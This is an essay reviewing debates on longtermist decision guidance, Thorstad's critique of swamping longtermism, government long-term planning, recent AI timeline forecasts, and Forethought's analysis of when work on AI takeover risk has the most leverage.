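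Cotton-Barratt gave a reason for optimism in a post that treats belief systems as attractors, which draw people in. He argued that altruistic people with enough self-awareness will see that it would be good if more people made decisions as they do, and will try to spread the approach. If they also seek the truth, they will correct their mistakes, much as scientists do. A reader replied that the major religions have spread far more successfully, although truth-seeking altruism has also existed for millennia. Another observed that science succeeded largely because people could see it was useful. Cotton-Barratt agreed about science, and said he had never claimed that altruistic decision-making was the strongest attractor. He also warned that he had done little to check the model against evidence. The comparison with science is least helpful for the long-run benefits of good decisions, because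 nobody alive can see them.

### Do everyday choices matter that much?

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad challenges the idea that such choices have much to do with the distant future. He says Cotton-Barratt suggests that people should make even most mundane decisions, such as choosing a topic for dinner-table conversation, to promote proxy goals that track far-future value. This goes a little further than what Cotton-Barratt wrote, because he gave Elmo as an example of someone pursuing the goal and did not say that everyone should choose dinner topics this way.

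Thorstad's target is a thesis he calls swamping longtermism. It is true of a decision when the option with the best prospects is nearly the best for the far future and its expected long-term benefit is larger than the expected short-term effect of every available option:

E[ΔL(o)] > max |E[ΔS(o′)]|

Here ΔL(o) is the long-term difference that option o makes, and ΔS(o′) is the short-term difference that any option o′ makes. For Elmo, the long-term benefits of one dinner would have to exceed the short-term good he could do by spending the evening and the grocery money in any other way.

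Thorstad thinks this is rarely true, first because effects fade. If an action's long-term effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives, the chance that they exceed 50 lives is below one in a million. He cites researchers who looked for persistent effects in history and mostly failed to find them. Half a century after American bombing, the worst-hit parts of Japan and Vietnam did not differ significantly from the least-hit on standard measures such as population and poverty. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

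Possible good and bad effects can also cancel, as in the planner's two stories about a future dictator. Thorstad uses a formula from economics to show how little a noisy forecast should move someone who starts out with no idea whether an action will help or harm. If the forecast is s, she should expect a benefit of D × s, where

D = 1 / (1 + σ²ₑ / σ²ᵤ).

The variance σ²ₑ measures the noise in the forecast, and σ²ᵤ measures the spread of benefits she thought possible beforehand. If σ²ₑ is 99 times σ²ᵤ, D is 0.01, and a forecast of 100 units of good justifies expecting only one.

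Finally, people can choose only from options they have noticed. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness, on exactly the right days, would greatly improve the course of history, but a donor with $5,000 who has never thought of that option is choosing among half a dozen well-known charities. Cotton-Barratt hopes that small opportunities with enormous leverage remain undiscovered. They may exist, but he needs guidance that helps people recognise them, and "improve decision-making" doesn't obviously do that.

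Thorstad allows that a few decisions escape these problems. His main example is the Space Guard Survey, a $70 million effort funded by the US Congress to track dangerous asteroids. Astronomers can predict impacts well, and preventing extinction would have lasting effects. However, his figure of about $7 per expected future life seems to leave out the chance of an impact. He puts the chance of a large impact at one per 6,000 centuries, the chance that it would cause extinction at one in a million, and his lowest estimate of future lives at 10¹³. Multiplying these gives about 1,700 expected lives, at a cost of $42,000 each. That is more than the several thousand dollars he gives for saving a life today, although his higher population estimates still make the survey very cheap per life.

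Thorstad has strengthened his challenge over time. In the 2021 working paper version, he wrote that "many" options have rapidly fading effects. In the latest version, forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, he says "most" and puts the burden on longtermists to show, case by case, why the problems don't apply. He also replaces a case study of childhood blindness with one on existential risk, in which effective altruists put at least $30 million into the AI company OpenAI, hoping to steer the industry towards safety. Thorstad notes that longtermists lost their places on its board in late 2023, and that the money may have helped a company that will build dangerous systems. The case is uncomfortably close to the web of virtue, since the donors were trying to improve decisions near a likely critical juncture.

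Cotton-Barratt's defenders can fairly answer that his advice doesn't require swamping. Helping children think clearly is worthwhile this year, and if what is good in the short run is often nearly best in the long run too, Bob has no conflict to resolve. Thorstad leaves that possibility open. But then concern for the distant future changes little about what Bob does. In reply to a comment, Cotton-Barratt claimed that indirect effects after 50 years or more matter more in expectation than the ones people observe directly. He thought this didn't depend on an astronomically large future. It still depends on effects persisting, so the evidence from bombed cities counts against it.

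A more promising answer is that changes to norms and attitudes may last longer than economic damage, in which case it makes sense for a blueprint to work on norms. The exceptions Thorstad lists involve such changes. The slave trade may have lowered trust in the African regions it hit hardest, the plough may have shaped the division of labour between men and women, and the Catholic Church may have influenced the psychology of whole populations. Researchers dispute these findings, though, and the causes were far larger in scale than a dinner party.

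Adding up the effects of everyone who follows the blueprint doesn't help much either. If a million people follow it and their effects simply add, the long-term and short-term effects both grow a millionfold, so the ratio between them stays the same. The balance shifts towards the long term only if something changes when enough people join in, such as voters coming to expect honesty from politicians.

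Greaves and Tarsney consider a more ambitious defence, which Thorstad discusses in a footnote. Many features of today's world may affect the expected value of the far future, so almost any choice will influence at least one of them. Thorstad answers that the influence may fade or cancel out before it outweighs nearer effects. To meet his challenge, a defender would need evidence about a particular norm, including how far it spreads and how long it lasts, and Cotton-Barratt provides none.

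### If everyone were a longtermist

In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar addressed a version of the question of what happens if nearly all of society follows such guidance. They considered societies with different degrees of commitment to longtermism, including a strict one that judges actions almost entirely by their expected effects on the far future.

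Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar argued that even a strictly longtermist state would spend heavily on its current population, because unhappy people are less productive and the state needs political stability. They compared it to a company that gives staff good offices and food because this raises profits. But they thought it conceivable that such a state would refuse to fund palliative care or long retirements, since dying and retired people contribute little to its goals. They also saw a danger that a dogmatic state would indoctrinate its citizens and keep them from finding better views.

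Their strict state therefore does badly under the timeless lens. This shows how much of the everyday blueprint's appeal comes from commonsense morality's rule against abandoning the dying. Because the strict state lacks that rule, it isn't a fair test of the blueprint.

A critic on the forum thought the danger was built into the system. Officials who serve people in the distant future can't check their results for generations, so they have to rely on measurable proxies. Once they reward people for meeting a proxy, it drifts away from the goal, and those who question it stop getting promoted. The critic's example was Soviet planning, in which factories maximised tonnage even when the products were useless. The objection applies more to a central state than to Bob and Elmo, who have no quotas to meet. It would start to apply to them if a longtermist movement began scoring its members on how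 well they improved decisions.

Cotton-Barratt said he basically agreed with the core of this criticism and wished the chapter had explored it further, though he thought the critic was attacking a claim that wasn't in the chapter. In the several years since they wrote the chapter, Hadshar had become more concerned that AI could make people instrumentally unnecessary, and was no longer confident that a longtermist state would have reason to look after them. Hadshar added that they had not meant to endorse the strict view, and that people's present experiences matter in themselves.

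The same worry applies to the everyday blueprint, because Cotton-Barratt's three reasons for following commonsense morality are also instrumental. Societies developed the rules that have served them well when they needed most of their members, and signaling good intent is worth less to people who no longer need anyone's cooperation. His warning about the harm that clever, overconfident people can do would still apply. A blueprint meant to last for centuries would be safer if it also included treating one another decently for its own sake.

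## How far ahead can such guidance look, and what does it mean for work on AI?

Cotton-Barratt's post on blueprints drew little public response. It has a score of 49 from readers' votes, and only one person commented, a policy adviser who uses the name weeatquince. The adviser accepted the invitation to describe a personal blueprint, which was to aim for the world in 30 years to be in the best possible state to face whatever comes next.

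The adviser chose 30 years because almost no governments or businesses plan further ahead. The adviser also doubted that many people needed the framework. It might help researchers decide what to study, and it helped the adviser, but most longtermists "are not making any such decisions". That seems too strong, since anyone choosing a career on longtermist grounds is making such a decision, although nobody else in the thread offered a blueprint.

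Cotton-Barratt liked the 30-year version and said he sometimes uses a similar one, though he often thinks about 50 years. He imagined that if critical junctures in AI development arrived in 40 years, the people building the key technology might have studied under professors who are students choosing careers today. He could picture influencing events through that chain, but at 60 years the influence felt too tenuous. For policy, he more or less agreed that a shorter horizon made sense.

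Thirty years is how far ahead institutions plan, and 50 is how far ahead one researcher can picture a chain of causes. Picturing a chain is much easier than predicting it. Suppose a chain has four steps, each with an even chance of happening if the earlier ones do: a student becomes a professor, the professor teaches someone who enters the field, that person works on the key technology, and the teaching changes what they do there. The whole chain then has a one in sixteen chance of happening. Trying to influence the technology this way may still be worthwhile, but only if the influence is likely to be good when it does arrive.

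### Planning in stages

The following autumn, weeatquince's *A practical guide to long-term planning* (2021) described how governments handle the problem, with examples mostly from Britain. Planners start with a vision, often without a date. They then set broad targets 10 to 30 years ahead, more detailed targets a few years ahead, and steps to take now. British climate policy follows this pattern. The law requires net zero emissions by 2050, a committee recommends limits for periods 5 to 15 years ahead, and the government chooses policies to meet them.

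Planners can look further ahead with adaptive plans because they expect to change them. They decide in advance what to monitor and which signs should prompt a change of course. The Environment Agency's plan for flooding in the Thames Estuary runs to 2100 and focuses on keeping options open as the risk changes.

The adviser also recommends robustness, which means choosing a plan that is unlikely to fail across different scenarios, assumptions and kinds of evidence. Suppose one plan does 100 units of good in one scenario and 50 units of harm in another, while a second plan does 20 units of good in the first scenario and 15 in the other. If the scenarios are equally likely, the first plan has the higher expected value, 25 against 17.5, but a robust planner would probably choose the second. Robustness is close to Cotton-Barratt's preference for blueprints that look good from several perspectives,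 and it has the same weakness, since planners can test only the scenarios they think of.

Limited foresight is a more likely reason for planners to stop at 30 years than short terms of office or the risk that something will wipe out the benefits first. The British government discounts future benefits by 3.5% a year, of which 0.5 points reflect a plain preference for the present, 2 points reflect economic growth, and 1 point covers catastrophes or windfalls that could cancel a policy's effects. Longtermists reject the preference for the present, and the adviser says the growth component drops out when extinction is at stake. At the remaining 1% a year, a benefit keeps about 74% of its value after 30 years and 61% after 50. Short terms of office explain some of the short-sightedness, but the adviser notes that foresters and climate planners, who have better reasons to look ahead, also concentrate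 on the next few decades.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the guide was about a different task. Longtermists mainly use their concern for the distant future to choose a cause, such as preventing human extinction, and he thinks much of the benefit comes from that choice. Planning methods help people do better within an area they have already chosen. Someone might choose nuclear disarmament on longtermist grounds and then work on restoring a lapsed missile treaty. Unlike a campaign to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2100, that short-term goal doesn't require a plan for the century.

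weeatquince mostly agreed, but wanted to use planning methods for choosing causes as well. The adviser regularly had to decide whether to approach politicians about AI, biological risks or better institutions, and found scenarios and short-term risk estimates more useful for this than research on the next thousand years.

Another reader asked what a 30-year vision for misaligned AI would even be, and what was wrong with warning important people, doing alignment research and getting people into influential positions. The adviser conceded that nobody needs a staged plan to see the value of interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside AI systems. The methods are better suited to problems such as giving the future developers of powerful AI incentives that match the common good. The reader wanted to see the methods applied to important longtermist problems before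 accepting them, and the adviser agreed with that test.

Blueprints can be used for either of Ord's tasks. Cotton-Barratt's example of looking for the most likely sources of astronomical suffering helps people choose a cause, while "be considerate" applies within any cause. Someone who has already decided to work on AI mainly needs help deciding what to do there, and the right choice depends heavily on how much time is left.

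### A 2040 goal and a 2027 forecast

Cotton-Barratt gave alignment progress by 2040 as a sample proxy goal when 2040 was 20 years away, well within both his horizon and the adviser's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

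If the forecasters are right, 2040 is a poor date for the goal. The progress that matters most would have to come about 13 years earlier, and a count taken in 2040 could include much work that AI did after the outcome was settled. A more useful proxy goal would be to find a reliable way to align an automated researcher before any company depends on one. The forecasters think companies are not on track to do this.

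Their forecasts have changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their group's earlier scenario. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

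Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

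Forecasts that change this fast can change again. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will begin to transform the world. That is a good reason to want guidance that works across a range of dates. But the range now has to include next year, and much of the guidance Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2020 and 2021 would take longer than that to work.

A student who starts training as a professor today will still be a student in 2027. An eight-year-old in Bob's class will be nine then, and will only just be old enough to have finished university in 2040. Each step in spreading virtues from person to person may take years. The routes that are still fast enough rely on people who already have relevant jobs, such as an engineer who can test a safety method this month or an official who is drafting rules now.

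Cotton-Barratt allowed for this, since he expected his everyday guidance to matter most for critical junctures more than 50 or 100 years away. He also offered the AI junctures 40 years off as an example rather than a forecast. So short timelines don't refute his everyday advice, but they make it a weak guide to developing AI.

### The case for slower work

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that finding the November forecasts convincing is not enough reason to prepare only for the earliest date. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill and Taylor compare how much good a strategy would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They call this leverage and leave aside how likely each scenario is.

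The answer depends on the kind of work. Some people try to stop AI from taking over. Others try to improve the future that follows if it doesn't, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. MacAskill and Taylor measure the two like this:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

trajectory impact = increase in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

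Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of the future without takeover by multiplying four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values have power, and that society avoids serious failures in thinking through its values and reconciling different ones. Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were much lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but he also put 2035 highest. In their view, a very early date makes extreme concentration of power more likely, and a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence.

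Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world therefore does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 points in the 2027 world on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. MacAskill and Taylor think well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to make the larger cut. They think funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully at short notice, so funders should aim nearer to 2035. For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, they tentatively favour 2045.

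The numbers are fragile, and MacAskill and Taylor say that on a different day they might have rated the 2027 future highest. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 also multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. MacAskill and Taylor also left aside how likely each future is, which can easily outweigh the differences in their ratings. If someone thinks the 2027 world is three times as likely as the 2035 one, and could reduce takeover risk equally in both, preparing for 2027 does roughly twice as much expected good on either MacAskill's or Taylor's figures. Forethought published the note ten months before the November forecasts.

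The argument still supports some slower work. Recruiting school and university students, backing politicians in junior offices and building a community of AI safety researchers in China are useful mainly if there is more time. People have to start such projects before they know whether they will have that time, so giving them up entirely would be a large bet on the early dates. Cotton-Barratt commented on drafts of the note, but MacAskill and Taylor don't discuss blueprints or lenses in it.

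### Which questions can wait?

In *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and a co-author argue that AI strategy researchers should favour questions about the early part of the AI transition, even over some that ultimately matter more. They expect AI to multiply humanity's capacity for strategic research a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, though they consider anything from 1.5 to 15 years possible. Work done now on a question that nobody needs answered before then may add very little.

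They would postpone most work on how to divide up galaxies and on legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents. They would work now on identifying which checks and balances AI will weaken, and on making early systems trustworthy enough for harder tasks. They still recommend a quick first look at the postponed questions, in case they have misjudged what can wait.

This advice fits the 2020 definition of a blueprint, but the three authors don't call it one or assess it through lenses. They use the phrase "foresight horizon" and advise against thinking much about developments beyond a medium-term one. They also look for features of the world at the end of the early period that would help later stages go well. These are effectively proxy goals, though they don't use that term. They credit none of this to the 2020 post, and Cotton-Barratt's part in both could explain the overlap.

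Their advice to postpone hard questions would probably do badly under the timeless lens. A strategist in 1870 had no reason to expect research capacity to grow a hundredfold within five years, so postponing them would have been neglect. If the present really is exceptional, this counts against the lens more than the advice. But the lens is meant to guard against passing beliefs like the belief that help is about to arrive.

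A commenter made a related objection using some simple mathematics. Suppose the value of an extra hour on a question is inversely proportional to all the work that people eventually do on it. If a hundred times as much work follows, an hour today is worth 1% of what it would otherwise be worth. If that happens with probability p, and otherwise no appreciable extra work follows, the expected value of an hour today, as a fraction of its value without later help, is

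(1 − p) + 0.01p.

At p = 0.5, this is 0.505, so a 50% chance of later help only halves the value of working now. One topic can easily suit a researcher more than twice as well as another, and the commenter concluded that the prospect of help should influence people's choices without ruling questions out. At p = 0.9, the value falls to 0.109, a much larger reduction.

The same assumptions suggest how to divide effort across a whole field. If people put 100 hours into a question that AI will not help with, they should put about 50 into an equally important one that AI has a 50% chance of helping with later, and about 10 if the chance is 90%. Even 10 hours is much more than a quick first look would take.

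Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but questioned the framing. Work on a postponable question matters mostly in worlds where the help never arrives, so he wanted to know how much influence people have in those worlds. If an hour does twice as much good there, the 50% reduction disappears. He was unsure whether people would have more or less influence there, and added that they might also be able to make the help more likely to arrive.

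He also thought the chance of help could exceed 90% for some questions. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that there would be far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon. The commenter expected few questions to exceed 90%. Outsiders may not have access to the best AI tools, the public may need time to get used to an idea before acting on it, and AI may become excellent at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. The last possibility is a particular problem if the November forecasts are right, because automated research could then transform the world before anyone has useful AI advice on how to respond. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody knows in what order these abilities will come.

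Another commenter pointed out that strategy is almost pure thinking, whereas other preparations, such as defences against engineered diseases, have delays that thinking can't remove. The shipping planner may have more to offer there than in AI strategy, because stocking warehouses with protective masks takes time, however good the advice is.

### Precision and reach

A rough note on the forum, by someone in the same circle of researchers, describes the problem as a trade-off. People can affect more by aiming at something large and distant than at something near and specific, but it is harder to have the effect they want. For example, starting a social movement extends a person's reach, but the movement may go off course or distort its original ideas.

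Some features of the world ease the trade-off. Lasting institutions can carry an effect forward, and normally rigid arrangements sometimes become easy to change, such as when a new declaration of rights is being drafted. The note's author also suggests that certain virtues may reinforce themselves, an idea close to the web of virtue. The author recommends targets that are near enough to predict and act on but influence much of what comes later. This is nearly the 2020 definition of a proxy goal, but the author doesn't use that term and says the ideas are probably not new.

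Cotton-Barratt favours paying more attention to AI's early effects, particularly on how people get information and coordinate. Forethought has published a series of proposals in this area, including *Design sketches for a more sensible world* and pieces on AI tools for collective epistemics, or how groups work out what is true. Cotton-Barratt writes that a major motive for the design sketches was to give people a nearer target they could visualise, even if it was flawed.

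The aim is similar to Cotton-Barratt's earlier goal of improving decision-making, but software could spread much faster than the habits Bob teaches his pupils. It remains uncertain whether better tools now would make the later stages of AI development go better. The note's author expects they would help, but admits that such causal links are hard to establish and that this may undermine the whole approach. A tool that makes arguments clearer could help a regulator notice a danger, but it could also help a company persuade the regulator that no danger exists.
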